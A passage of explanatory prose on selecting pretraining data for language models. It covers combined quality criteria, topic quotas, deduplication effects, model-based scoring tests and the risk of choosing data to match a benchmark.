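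Combining criteria does not always help. Wettig and colleagues merged the samples for their four criteria and drew 30 billion tokens from the merged set. The average task score was 45.7, lower than for educational value or facts alone, probably because a quarter of the text came from writing style, the weakest criterion.

Fang and colleagues ranked documents by a classifier's score and by how many copies existed on the web, then used the worse of the two ranks, so a document had to do well on both. Selecting documents this way gave 46.0 on MMLU, compared with 40.0 when they selected by number of copies alone. As with an ensemble of reward models, requiring agreement protects against errors that the measures don't share.

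Quotas limit how far a selection can shift between subjects or sources. They make the score a page needs to be selected depend on its category, which is a coarse form of conditioning applied during selection rather than inside the scorer. *Olmo 3* likewise sets the mix of topics separately from selecting documents by quality.

A quota protects only the categories it is set for. QuRating kept Wikipedia's share of the data fixed, but this did not protect the languages within Wikipedia. Quotas can also force a developer to keep poor documents from a category that has few good ones. Subtracting each prompt's mean score had a similar drawback in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments.

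Removing duplicates is a simple way to increase variety, but it can discard information about quality. Fang and colleagues tested this on random selections of 138 billion tokens. Keeping or dropping all copies of a document together gave an average of 34.1, because the selection contained many repeats. Removing all duplicates before selecting gave 41.7. Selecting at random without removing duplicates gave 44.4, the best of the three. A selection this small rarely includes the same document twice, but it is more likely to include documents with many copies, and those tend to be better.

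Developers can also base scores on how the text affects a trained model. Nait Saada and colleagues cite methods that predict how close a document is to evaluation tasks, or learn how to combine several quality ratings. They propose a test in which one dataset counts as better than another if a model trained on the first predicts text from the second better than a model trained on the second does. When the team created bad text by shuffling the tokens in documents, the datasets with less shuffled text mostly passed. Datasets selected by a quality classifier didn't show this pattern. The results for shuffled text changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so small models might be enough to run the test.

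Basing scores on benchmark results makes the benchmark the target. When Nait Saada and colleagues used ARC-Easy as the good collection, they got the highest accuracy on ARC-Easy. To find out whether data selected this way improves a model more broadly, developers need to test the model on tasks that weren't used to choose the data.
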